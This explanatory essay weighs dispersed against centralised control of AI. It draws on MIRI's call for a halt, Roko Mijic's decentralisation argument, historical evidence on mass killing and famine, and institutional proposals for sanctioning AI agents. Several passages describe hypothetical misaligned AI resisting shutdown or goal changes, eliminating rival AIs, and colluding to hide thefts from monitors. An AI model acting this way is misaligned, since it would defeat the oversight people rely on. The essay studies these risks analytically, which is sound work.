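# Does AI risk resemble the risks of human society, and should control of AI be dispersed or centralised?

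## What exactly is in dispute?

A central question in AI safety and AI governance is who should be able to build, own and use AI systems at least as capable as people, and who should be able to stop others from doing so. People answer it differently depending on which danger they have in mind. One danger is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The usual scenario starts with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive abilities. Another danger is a human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check.

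A human takeover does not require AI to malfunction. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, begins with the lucky case in which AI reliably does what its operators want. Those operators still gain immense power as AI replaces the people they used to depend on, which could produce states that answer to nobody and are more stable and totalitarian than any before. "Power concentration" is a broader term than "human takeover" and covers any process, sudden or slow, that leaves decisive power with very few people or AI systems.

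A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. If everyone has powerful AI, no small group can monopolise it, but nobody can easily stop someone from building it recklessly. Putting AI under a single authority makes reckless building harder, but it also makes it much easier for whoever runs that authority to monopolise AI.

An exchange on LessWrong shows the disagreement in simple form. In August 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, posted *The Problem*, an essay calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Roko Mijic, a long-time participant in these debates, commented that the essay misunderstands how the world works. He wrote that outcomes come from systems of interacting agents, and hardly ever from the whims of one powerful agent. He thought restricting AI through government would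 repeat a mistake that human history has already exposed, and that "real AI Safety will just look like Human Safety", by which he meant openness, freedom, good institutions and decentralisation. Another commenter replied that people in AI safety often underrate this line of thought, and that anyone new to the question should take it seriously. The commenter still rejected it, arguing that people concentrating power and AIs taking over are very different situations, and that it would be unsurprising if they needed different handling.

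### The argument in steps

An agent, in this debate, is anything that acts in pursuit of goals: a person, a firm, an AI system. An institution is a set of rules, with ways of enforcing them, that shapes how agents deal with one another. With those two words in hand, Mijic's argument comes to this:

1. The problems of human society emerge from the interaction of many agents and do not depend on human biology.
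2. Advanced AIs will form a society of many agents.
3. Among humans, dispersed power does better than concentrated power.
4. Therefore, disperse AI.

The argument depends most on premise 1, because it lets evidence about people count as evidence about machines. If theft, corruption and tyranny come from the incentives agents face, any population of agents with similar incentives should have the same problems and respond to the same cures. For premise 2, Mijic predicts dozens or hundreds of AI designs, running as thousands to quintillions of instances (running copies of a model), many of them grouped into competing firms. For premise 3, he points to highly centralised human systems, whose record he calls very bad.

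Mijic's conclusion, in his own terms, is to decentralise, open-source and strongly limit government power. Decentralisation means spreading access to AI, or authority over it, across many independent holders. Its most thorough form is the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. As an exception, Mijic does favour narrow measures against particularly bad dangers, such as biological risks.

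Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion in step 4, because it depends on two further assumptions. Premise 3 compares ways of dividing power among people, who are roughly equal in ability and all belong to the society in question. Step 4 assumes that whatever makes dispersal work among people also works among AIs, and between AIs and people. It also assumes that dispersing AI disperses power, which is not obvious if a few actors own most of the computers that run the AI.

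The commenter who answered Mijic disputed premise 2 and premise 1. On the society of many agents, the commenter suggested that the AIs may be copies of a few models with the same hidden goals, so millions of them would amount to a handful of parties. Such AIs would be prone to collude, that is, to cooperate with one another against the people or rules they are meant to serve. The commenter also disputed the claim that social problems do not depend on what humans are like, pointing to AIs so much more capable than humans that nobody can tell what their actions will lead to. Rewards and penalties work on people partly because others can see, more or less, what they have done.

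Another commenter in the thread granted the markets, firms and property rights, but thought humans would still lose everything lawfully, through contracts, lobbying and clever advertising. This critic thinks the conclusion doesn't follow from premise 3, because a rule that served humans among humans may not serve them among agents much smarter than they are. A similar fear is gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any seizure of power.

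The remaining dispute is over premise 3. Few people in this debate, if any, prefer concentrated power as a general rule for human societies, but some doubt that the case for dispersal extends to AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats concentration through AI as an especially pressing problem. Yet the first counter-argument it lists is that concentration could reduce other risks from AI. Another is that power might stay distributed by default, which would support Mijic's picture but also make a policy of dispersal less necessary.

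How much of this matters depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff may be fast or slow, and one project or many may lead it. A commenter on Mijic's side of the thread acknowledged this dependence. The commenter's strongest claim, that centralising AI would merely enable tyranny, was about a world where takeoff is slow and further intelligence brings diminishing returns. So the argument for dispersal, at least in its careful form, depends on such conditions.

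### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI begins by arguing that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level, since computers are faster than brains, have larger memories, and can be expanded by connecting more chips. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human player in three days. MIRI proposes a lower bound on superintelligence: a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, completing about two hundred years of scientific work each week. It concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but expects such minds to find ways to need fewer experiments.

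The next point concerns goals. To finish a long and difficult task, a system has to keep steering towards its target when things go wrong. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which readily changes its plans but always keeps playing to win. A superintelligence would need the same persistence across the whole range of human activity, and a person who tried to switch it off or change its goal would be another obstacle. Nearly every goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running and controls more resources, so this behaviour requires no survival instinct or ill will.

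MIRI thinks developers do not know how to give an AI a good goal. Engineers today train an AI by rewarding certain behaviour, which preserves whatever inner machinery produces that behaviour, rather than by writing aims into it directly. The essay compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes and left us with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served the purpose until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI could behave well throughout training and turn out to have been pursuing something else once it has new options.

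Together, these steps lead to a superintelligence that is likely to have the wrong goals and able to achieve them, with humans as an obstacle. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if no aggressive policy response comes soon. This figure is a judgement, and the essay gives no calculation for it. Another participant in the thread, who shares much of the worry, put the chance of AI takeover at about 35% and complained that the essay skips over a possible period of years in which human-level AIs could help with the problem.

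MIRI's policy follows from its claim that nobody can own a superintelligence. MIRI likens such a system to a "global suicide bomb", which kills its developer along with everyone else, so in its view it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds it, or whether the country is a democracy. MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on development, with tight control over what is needed to build such a system, at least until there is a scientific consensus that development can go ahead safely. The most urgent step is what the essay calls an "off switch" for frontier AI development. Governments would identify the relevant projects, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who gives the order to stop. MIRI argues that oversight by the United States and a few allies would not be enough.

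MIRI's view conflicts most directly with Mijic's premise 2, the society of many AIs. A second superintelligence with different goals is one of the few things that could threaten the first, so the first would have good reason to remove its rivals or prevent anyone from building them, and the society would never form. This argument holds only if the first system is far enough ahead to act before it has equals. Mijic's side rejects that claim about takeoff.

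A defender of MIRI's position in the thread argued that having many AIs would not help, and compared the problem to a city raising a dragon. Whatever the keepers learn from the harmless hatchling has to hold for the adult the first time, because the adult can burn the city down. A city with a hundred dragons, each with a confident owner and growing at a slightly different rate, still faces the same leap from hatchling to adult. The best reply in the thread was that such a leap can be safe, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The dragon analogy shows that experience with weak systems might fail to carry over to strong ones. Whether it probably will fail depends on the details of AI training, which the analogy does not address.

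### Holding AI and deciding about it

The terms "decentralise" and "centralise" are ambiguous here. Decentralisation can mean that many people hold AI or that many people share in decisions about it, and either can happen without the other. When a company releases an open-weight model, millions of people may hold it, but the company alone decided how to train it and whether to release it. A country could also keep its most powerful AI in one guarded building and let an elected parliament decide what it is used for.

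Centralised control means placing the building, use or prohibition of powerful AI under one authority or a few. This definition, too, covers two quite different proposals. One body might build AI on everyone's behalf, as a single national or international project would, or one body might forbid everyone to build it. The builder would have the most powerful system in the world, and the obvious fear is what it would do with that system. A body that forbids AI would have no such system if it followed its own rule, but it would have the power to inspect computers and shut down projects, and somebody would have to watch how it used that power.

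MIRI wants a central authority to prohibit superintelligence, and it explicitly rejects the idea that the right people should build it before the wrong people do. Mijic's gravest warnings, about a ruler who promises safety from bad AI and delivers a police state, apply most strongly to an authority that builds superintelligence itself. So the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, since neither wants a trusted government to race to superintelligence. They still disagree sharply about a ban. Mijic sees even a government department for AI safety as a step towards the centralised world he fears, and he thinks slowing AI down makes matters worse by giving a larger advantage to whoever moves first.

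### Who ends up with power, and how

The dispute also needs a way of sorting bad outcomes, because "AI takes over" and "a dictator takes over" are only two of them. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, who writes on the risk of AI concentrating power, draws a two-by-two table. One axis is whether AIs or humans end up with concentrated power. The other is whether someone seeks that power or it emerges with nobody planning it. With an illustration in each cell, it looks like this:

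| | AIs end up with the power | Humans end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| **Power-seeking** | A misaligned AI plans and carries out a takeover | A head of state or company uses AI to seize control |
| **Emergent** | Gradual disempowerment, as institutions hand more and more decisions to AI | Automation gathers wealth and military strength in the hands of a few owners |

Hadshar explained, when asked, that the second axis is about whether an actor consciously tries to bring the concentration about, not how fast it happens. A group of politicians with a ten-year plan to erode a democracy and then seize power over the world belongs near the power-seeking end, however slowly they move. In her example for the other end, which could unfold in months, AI becomes extremely good at persuasion before anyone has defences against it, and competitors deploy it because they would fall behind if they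 held back. She treats both axes as spectra, expects most real cases to mix the two ends, and sees no obvious reason to prefer human concentration to AI concentration.

Hadshar also takes up Nora Ammann's suggestion that three things currently keep power in check. Formal checks such as courts and elections limit it. Money and military force are spread among rival actors, who can resist one another. People also have access to information, and truth is often more convincing than lies. AI could overwhelm any of these checks by making some actors much faster and more capable than the rest, and a failure in one makes the others easier to break. Mijic's "good institutions" are made of these same checks, so his remedy depends on their surviving the arrival of the AI they are supposed to restrain.

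Her main reservation about her own table is that a misaligned takeover or gradual disempowerment need not concentrate power. It might instead produce what she calls a power shift, in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human. This matters a great deal for the argument over dispersal, because such a world could satisfy every demand for competition and dispersed power while giving people no say in it.

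## What does human history show about concentrated and dispersed power?

Mijic's third premise was that dispersed power works better among humans than concentrated power. Social scientists have tested versions of this claim by studying mass killing, famine and economic growth. Nearly all their evidence compares democracies with autocracies, so it concerns how well other people can check a government and bears only indirectly on how widely power should be dispersed.

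### Mass killing

The best-known figures come from R. J. Rummel, a political scientist who coined the word "democide" for the murder of unarmed people by a government. The term covers genocide, massacres and deaths in forced-labour camps, but not soldiers' deaths in battle. His 1994 article *Power Kills* drew on almost 8,200 estimates from over a thousand sources and covered 219 regimes and groups. He concluded that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle.

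Rummel sorted the regimes into democratic, authoritarian and totalitarian by how arbitrarily their rulers could act. He then added up the lowest and the highest estimates for each type. The three ranges did not overlap, with democracies lowest and totalitarian regimes highest. In *20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject, Rummel explains this pattern by the number of independent groups in a free society. Churches, unions, parties and newspapers pull people in different directions, so a faction that wants to murder fellow citizens struggles to unite the elite behind it, and somebody is likely to leak the plan.

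Rummel's counts are rough. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff complained that he nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. His most probable figure for the Soviet Union was 62 million, within a range from 28 million to 127 million. Gleditsch (2017), in *Rudy Rummel*, advises readers to treat all such figures as approximations. Rummel later raised his world total to 262 million, adding 38 million deaths for the famine under Mao and 50 million for colonial rule, according to a note on his web page, also called *20th Century Democide*.

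The colonial addition is awkward for his thesis, because several colonial powers had elected governments at home. Before this revision, he had estimated that murder by democracies accounted for about 1% of the century's deaths from war and democide. But such errors would not erase the contrast in how governments treated their own citizens.

Harff's deeper objection was that Rummel had not explained the killing. She calls a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause". Saudi Arabia is among the world's most authoritarian states and has not murdered millions of people. Democratic Sri Lanka, facing a rebellion in 1989–90, sent out military squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. In her own statistical work, mass killing is more likely when a regime holds an ideology that excludes part of the population, or draws its support from an ethnic minority.

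Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, tested the link between democracy and mass killing more formally. They listed 163 mass killings in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998, and matched each decade to the country's income and its score on a ten-point index of democracy. The most democratic quarter of their sample accounted for only 0.1% of the deaths. But killings were most frequent in the second most democratic quarter, so they did not become steadily rarer as democracy rose. After adjusting for income, the researchers found a clearly lower risk only in countries that kept a perfect score for a whole decade, where it was about two-thirds lower. They warn that lower scores may also have had an effect that they failed to detect, and that the association may not be causal.

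In the nineteenth century, the more democratic countries were more likely to commit massacres, largely because they were conquering colonies. Democratic checks mostly protected people who could vote. Easterly and colleagues point out that in most massacres by democracies the victims had no vote. Colonised peoples had none, and neither did the Native Americans whom the United States killed within its own territory.

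### Famine and growth

Famine is a cleaner test of whether checks on rulers save lives, because governments can usually prevent it. Its victims are poor people who can no longer afford food, so a government can keep them alive by offering paid public work. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report the hunger, and politicians who ignore it expect to lose the next election. India had famines until the end of British rule, the last in 1943, but none after independence. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961. The government kept its disastrous policies for three years, with no opposition party or free press to challenge them.

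Critics object that some democracies have had famine deaths and that Sen's argument does not explain why some autocracies prevent them (Plümper and Neumayer 2007). The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* supports a weaker version of the rule. It counts 22 African famines since independence, of which thirteen happened under autocracies without meaningful elections, eight under autocracies that held unfree ones, and one in an electoral democracy, in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016 during the Boko Haram insurgency. These shares overstate democracy's advantage somewhat, because autocracies governed most of Africa for most of the period.

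Individual rulers matter a great deal in this history. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Who is the World’s Greatest Famine Criminal?*, fourteen leaders presided over 80 million famine deaths, more than half the world's total over 155 years. The same account holds Winston Churchill heavily responsible for starvation in Bengal, where the starving could not vote him out.

In 1999 Sen thought it plausible that democracy had no clear effect on growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that a country that becomes democratic has about 20% higher income per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have had. Countries tend to become democratic after an economic slump, which makes naive comparisons misleading, so the paper compared countries with similar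 recent growth. It also used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, which push countries towards democracy for reasons that have little to do with their own economies. The 20% figure is an average, so it is compatible with exceptions as large as China's growth under one-party rule.

### When central authority breaks down

The same sources contain much evidence against the simplest reading of Mijic's premise. In the data of Easterly and colleagues, five episodes account for 71% of all deaths. Two of them, in China in 1850–73 and 1920–48, occurred during periods of rebellion, warlord rule and civil war, when no government firmly controlled the country. Rummel's own list of killers includes the Chinese warlords, who had divided power among themselves by force.

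Harff reports that genocides often follow abrupt changes of power, and that failed attempts to introduce democracy contributed to the killing in Rwanda and Burundi. But with other risk factors present, she found that the collapse of an autocracy was three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder as the collapse of a democracy. Famine also often accompanies disorder, and 17 of the 22 African cases occurred during armed conflict.

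Murder rates over a longer period support the same conclusion. The criminologist Manuel Eisner used historical records from western Europe to estimate that late medieval societies had more than twenty killings a year per 100,000 people. By the twentieth century the figure was closer to one. In the meantime, states had disarmed private armies and replaced feuds with courts. Eisner also credits changes in manners and self-control, and these causes are hard to separate. Still, few historians would attribute the decline to more people having the means of violence.

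So the democracies with the best records disperse power only partly. Many people share in deciding what the state does, but the state alone runs the army and the police.

### Nuclear weapons, smallpox and the ozone layer

Central or tightly coordinated control has also reduced some dangers that cross borders. Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for AI, though the world never put them under one authority. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous atomic activity, but the Soviet Union refused. Under the more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire the weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. That material is scarce, and making it usable in a bomb takes large industrial plants.

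President Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. This is partly because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and alliances that reduced countries' need for their own weapons. These arrangements have done much less to restrain the governments that already had the weapons. In the United States, the power to use them is concentrated in one person, since the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

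The campaign to eradicate smallpox centralised strategy and information, while national health services did the work on the ground. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified the campaign in 1967, checked vaccine quality and collected reports of outbreaks. One of the most important methods came from field workers in Nigeria who were short of vaccine and found that they could stop an outbreak by tracing infected people and vaccinating those around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

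Governments then centralised stocks of the smallpox virus. After a laboratory outbreak in Birmingham killed a medical photographer in 1978, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only the United States and the Soviet Union officially held any. This made an accident less likely, but it depended on trusting both countries. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later described how the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon.

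To protect the ozone layer, governments centralised the rules and left production to private firms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a common timetable for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Its members soon added a fund to help poorer countries switch, and they can speed up the timetable without negotiating a new treaty. They have since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Air measurements have also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned gas, which they traced largely to eastern China. The emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

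None of these bodies had anything like the powers of a totalitarian state. Each dealt with a narrow danger that nearly every government wanted to reduce, and each could look for physical traces such as uranium, a rash or a gas in the air.

### A strong state with divided parts

People have long tried to design governments that are strong enough to keep order but too constrained to become tyrannies. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave", with no aim but his private interest, and design the government so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Hume did not think people were really that bad, but he thought they behaved worse in groups than alone, because a man who serves his party can count on its approval and care less about anyone else's.

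In *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth* (1752), Hume sketched one such system. He concentrated all executive power in a senate of one hundred, which would also debate every new law first. He dispersed the final vote on laws among ten thousand representatives, who would meet separately in a hundred counties. Meeting apart would let them deliberate without turning into a mob, and the distances would make it hard for any faction to organise them all.

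James Madison made a similar argument for the American constitution. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) he wrote that its designers must first "enable the government to control the governed" and then oblige it to control itself. He considered elections the main safeguard but thought they needed support. He wanted each branch to have the legal means to resist the others, and its officials to have a personal motive to use them, hence his line that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Dividing authority between the states and the federal government added another barrier. He also expected a large country to contain so many interests that a majority would seldom unite to oppress a minority.

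Rummel's explanation of why free societies rarely murder their citizens is close to Madison's argument, and it has the same weakness. A balance among the powerful does little for people who have no share of that power, such as those who remained enslaved under Madison's constitution.

### One international body or many

There is no world government to divide in this way, so countries usually have to choose between one international body and a patchwork of them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks at how earlier arrangements of both kinds fared.

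Their best example of a strong centre is the World Trade Organization. Its rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental policy has no such centre, which caused problems for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The protocol encouraged firms to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Its members took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment that addressed this. Taking part in many separate bodies is also expensive, and poorer countries and campaign groups cannot send experts to every meeting.

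However, large central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Once it exists, a central body gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite complaints of undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It may also have to weaken its rules to attract members, as negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement did to bring in the United States. When a central forum stalls, people may need another one. Campaigners against landmines, for example, left a deadlocked United Nations process and obtained a ban through a separate treaty. But powerful countries can use the same freedom to move an issue to whichever body suits them, as they did with intellectual property.

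Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body can do better than fragmented institutions if it covers a coherent set of issues and can adapt, but that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation. Success may also depend on who backs it. The United States supported the main trade and financial institutions, which may only have formalised the power it already had. AI is a hard case for a central body because the technology changes quickly and the leading countries have been reluctant to accept global rules on related military matters.

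### Unchecked power and central authority

Mijic is right that the most centralised human systems have a terrible record, but those systems also had rulers whom nobody could check. Nobody could vote Stalin or Mao out, publish the death toll or safely refuse an order. By contrast, the WHO ran a worldwide campaign from one headquarters but could not compel any government to join. The historical evidence counts heavily against unchecked power, but it does not amount to a case against central authority in general.

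For AI, this history is compatible with a central body that has a limited task, provided that others can see what it does and stop it. It does not support a single authority that answers to nobody, or the release of every dangerous capability to everyone. It is uncertain how far this lesson carries over, because every check described here relied on rulers needing other people. Stalin needed guards and informers, and a modern president needs soldiers who will obey, but those who worry about AI-enabled coups fear that a future ruler might need hardly anyone.

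## Why might a society of AIs be kept safe the way human societies are?

Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to assume that every man was a knave. Some people would extend this advice to AIs. If good rules can make selfish people behave decently, they might do the same for AIs whose goals developers failed to set correctly. Humanity could then survive that failure, which MIRI expects to be fatal.

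### Firms, markets and a cat food coup

Mijic's case depends on there being many competing AI firms, which he predicts in his comment under MIRI's essay. He claims that a firm can be better aligned than the agents inside it, and an economy better aligned than its firms. In a shop, for example, the cashier might like to steal from the till, but wants to keep the job and knows that somebody else counts the money. The owner may care only about profit, but customers who get bad service go elsewhere. So the shop can serve the public well even if nobody in it cares much about the public. Mijic borrows Adam Smith's observation that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest.

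Mijic thinks almost no human worker is aligned by the standard that AI researchers apply to machines. People mostly do their jobs for the money, and only partly because they want the work done. He considers this healthy because paying customers constantly show a business whether its work is any good, whereas a charity has no such feedback and can go on doing something useless.

His main example is a cat food company staging a military coup. It has a reason of sorts to do so, since owning all the world's resources would let it make as much cat food as it liked. Mijic expects the coup to fail. While the company plotted, its competitors would take its customers by testing new flavours and improving their marketing. Governments and police would also intervene, and they would probably win, because they specialise in preventing coups and start with more resources. A misaligned AI firm would likewise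 face every other AI firm, as well as governments with their own AI.

Losing customers would not matter to a company whose coup succeeded quickly, so the example depends mostly on the specialists, who need AI roughly as good as the plotters'. Roko Mijic gives a reason to expect that they will have it in *Roko on AI risk* (2025). He argues that each improvement in AI takes far more data and computing power than the last, so nobody can build a superintelligence overnight in a basement.

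AI firms would also need a motive to support law and order. Mijic argues that the waste caused by theft and violence would give them one. A burglar may smash a door to take a necklace and sell it for a tenth of its value, while the whole street spends money on locks. Nearly everyone does better under a system that prevents this, so Mijic calls such systems "a super-convergent feature of reality". MIRI argues that agents with very different goals will all want more resources. Mijic in effect replies that they will also want protection from one another. He adds that an AI economy growing out of today's would start with today's property rules, which is why he wants AI to spread through the economy without much restriction. He admits that AIs could in principle adopt property rules that leave humans out, but he thinks such rules would be hard to reach by small steps.

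Someone in the thread suggested that superintelligent firms would find it easy to join forces and take everything from humans. A reply in keeping with Mijic's argument compared such firms to lawyers and accountants, who write the contracts and so could in theory all conspire to write one that gives them their clients' money. In practice, they protect their professions from competition and charge a bit more, which is much safer and takes much less coordination. Another commenter replied that lawyers would be more dangerous if they outnumbered everyone else by millions, thought faster and had military supremacy. Still, the comparison shows that conspirators need a prize worth the risk and the trouble of organising, as well as the ability to conspire.

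The idea that there will be many AIs rather than one has support from outside this debate. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy that relied on them. They also note that some reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, have begun to produce debates between different points of view. Researchers found that encouraging these debates in models such as DeepSeek-R1 made the answers more accurate. The paper concludes that policies against a single all-powerful mind may be aimed at something that will never exist. But the voices in such a debate all belong to one model, so while the finding is good evidence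 that argument helps with hard problems, it is weak evidence that separate AIs will have interests different enough to keep one another in check.

### Law before shared values

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar position in *Prefer Law to Values* by thinking about law. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like in future, most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay beneath them. At a workshop soon afterwards, two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very capable robots but thought it vital that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

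Hanson asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. Most people would want to live near friends, in a place where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and they had little reason to fear robbery or murder. Hardly anyone would look for a country of short, sickly people, or choose one by its answers to a survey on values. Hanson thinks we should judge robots in much the same way. As long as they are not vastly more capable than we are, we should want them to be able, peaceful partners. What they want matters little if they get it by trading.

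Hanson compares the choice humans would face once robots are far more capable to picking a country to retire in. Humans would have few skills left to sell and would live on what they owned, so they would mainly need the robots to respect their property. He thinks this respect could last if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves, because they would then have their own reasons to maintain that law. They might still stop applying it to humans.

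Hanson accepts that values matter to some extent. Newcomers with the vote could overturn the law, and very unhappy ones could revolt. Shared tastes also have smaller effects, such as increasing the supply of a popular food in shops or crowding a popular hiking trail. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he notes that shared tastes can make conflict worse, as when people who want a house with a sea view have to compete with richer neighbours who want the same.

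Law has the practical advantage that other people can check whether an agent has obeyed it. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson discusses an ideal favoured by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which people could prove that an AI and every system it built would always have benign values. Hanson thinks it is far easier and safer to enforce contracts, for which history offers many successful models. A court can find out whether a seller delivered the goods without a theory of the seller's mind.

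*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that Hanson's argument is ambiguous about what it means to share values. Two people who each want pleasure for themselves share a value, but neither benefits from the other having it. Researchers who want AI to share our values mean that it should want good things for us, which in principle would be far better for us than having to trade with it. So Hanson has a case for law as a fallback, but he hasn't shown that law would be as good as giving AI good values, if developers could do that.

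A commenter under Hanson's post raised the harder problem that if engineers can build robots that value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other good values by the same means. An AI might obey the law because its makers built it to, but then they have already solved the problem of giving AIs good values, which relying on law was supposed to avoid. Hanson's proposal offers something new only if AIs obey because breaking the law would leave them worse off.

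### Many centres of power

Another commenter under Hanson's post thought that honest markets have existed only where something stopped the elite from cheating. On this view, the law must include effective ways to keep power from being centralised, and competition among many AIs might be one of them.

A broader argument is that dispersed power makes a society more resilient. A misaligned AI with little power can do only limited harm, so a society that keeps every AI fairly weak can survive mistakes about their goals. An animal, for example, can survive the loss of any one cell, and its immune system attacks cells that multiply at the expense of the rest. Engineers who build large computer systems keep copies of their data in several places so that no single breakdown destroys it. During the first Covid lockdowns, shops still had food because huge numbers of businesses adapted in their own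 ways.

Resilience of this kind is inefficient. The spare computers sit idle most of the time, and a parliament takes longer to decide than a dictator. Competition therefore tends to concentrate power, and a society that wants to keep power dispersed has to choose to accept the inefficiency. This is somewhat at odds with Mijic's wish for a very limited government, because somebody has to stop the most successful AI firm from buying up or disabling the others.

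Evans and colleagues want governments to have AIs with different, openly stated values that check private AIs and one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine an executive-branch AI's risk assessments. They contrast this with a financial regulator that relies on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading platforms colluding. They compare their scheme to a courtroom, which works because the judge, attorney and jury have defined roles, no matter who fills them.

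Roko Mijic makes a similar comparison with a king, who leaves nearly all policing to his subjects. He expects AIs to do most of the work of aligning other AIs in the same way. Kings have ruled successfully like this, but Roman emperors relied on the Praetorian Guard for protection, and the guards murdered several of them. A ruler who cannot do the policing himself is safe only while his protectors are unable or unwilling to act together against him.

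Backups also have to be separate to be useful, since one fire can destroy two copies of a file kept in the same building. Similarly, a thousand AIs that run on the same model, or depend on the same data centre, may be no more resilient than one.

### Making crime unprofitable

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) explains that secure property rights make theft less profitable than trade without making people less greedy. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that researchers should treat safety as a feature of the institutions in which agents operate, as well as of each model.

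Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give the idea a mathematical form. They use game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Let *a* stand for the actions of all the agents together, and *u(a)* for the payoff that one agent gets from them. An institution changes this payoff by subtracting a sanction, *S(a)*, from any agent that breaks the rules:

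*new payoff = u(a) − S(a)*

Suppose an AI adviser that manages a client's savings earns 1 for honest work and could get 11 by stealing, so theft gains it 10. If a sanction of 12 is certain to follow any theft, stealing brings 11 − 12 = −1, while honest work still brings 1. In general, obeying is the better choice whenever the sanction is larger than the gain from disobeying. This holds whether the adviser wants the money for a charity or for paperclips, as long as the sanction takes away more of whatever it wants than the theft would bring.

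The proof shows that when every agent obeys the rules, none can do better by changing its behaviour alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Pierucci and colleagues also describe obedience as the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, but their proof does not show this. It also does not rule out a group of agents breaking the rules together and hiding one another's thefts.

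A sanction can work only if someone detects the offence, judges the evidence and imposes the penalty. Pierucci and colleagues propose to do this with a "governance graph", a public map of the legal standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. In one version, an agent starts as active, can fall to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can move back up through good behaviour. One program checks records of the agents' actions and messages against a published list of offences, and another applies the penalties. The system works from outside the agents, so its designers do not have to understand what goes on inside them.

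Pierucci and colleagues see a further advantage to governing agents by a rulebook when the population is large. Two agents that behave well alone may behave badly together, and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. Checking every pair soon becomes impractical, whereas inspectors need to check the rulebook only once and then monitor each agent. But the rulebook passes inspection only if its sanctions exceed what agents can gain by breaking the rules. If large groups can gain more this way than small ones, a sanction adequate for ten agents may be too small for a thousand.

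Pierucci and colleagues also recognise that people keep many rules out of conscience, shame or concern for their reputation, and would do so even if they were sure of getting away with a breach. AIs may have no reliable equivalent, so formal penalties alone would have to deter them from breaking rules. They take this as a reason to build stronger institutions. This difference also weakens the evidence from human societies, including Mijic's shops and firms, because few of them have ever had to rely only on penalties.

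### Advisers who watch one another

Mijic's own proposal relies on AIs to detect misconduct by other AIs. He expects people to have "Guardian Angel" AIs before AI becomes wildly superintelligent. These would represent people's interests, as lawyers and financial advisers do now. Even AIs that hated their client could be useful, because several of them could watch one another. If one acted against the client, others would report it with proof and earn a reward. The offender would be deleted, and any AI that provably kept quiet would be punished. Mijic thinks the client is safe as long as the AIs find it hard to coordinate.

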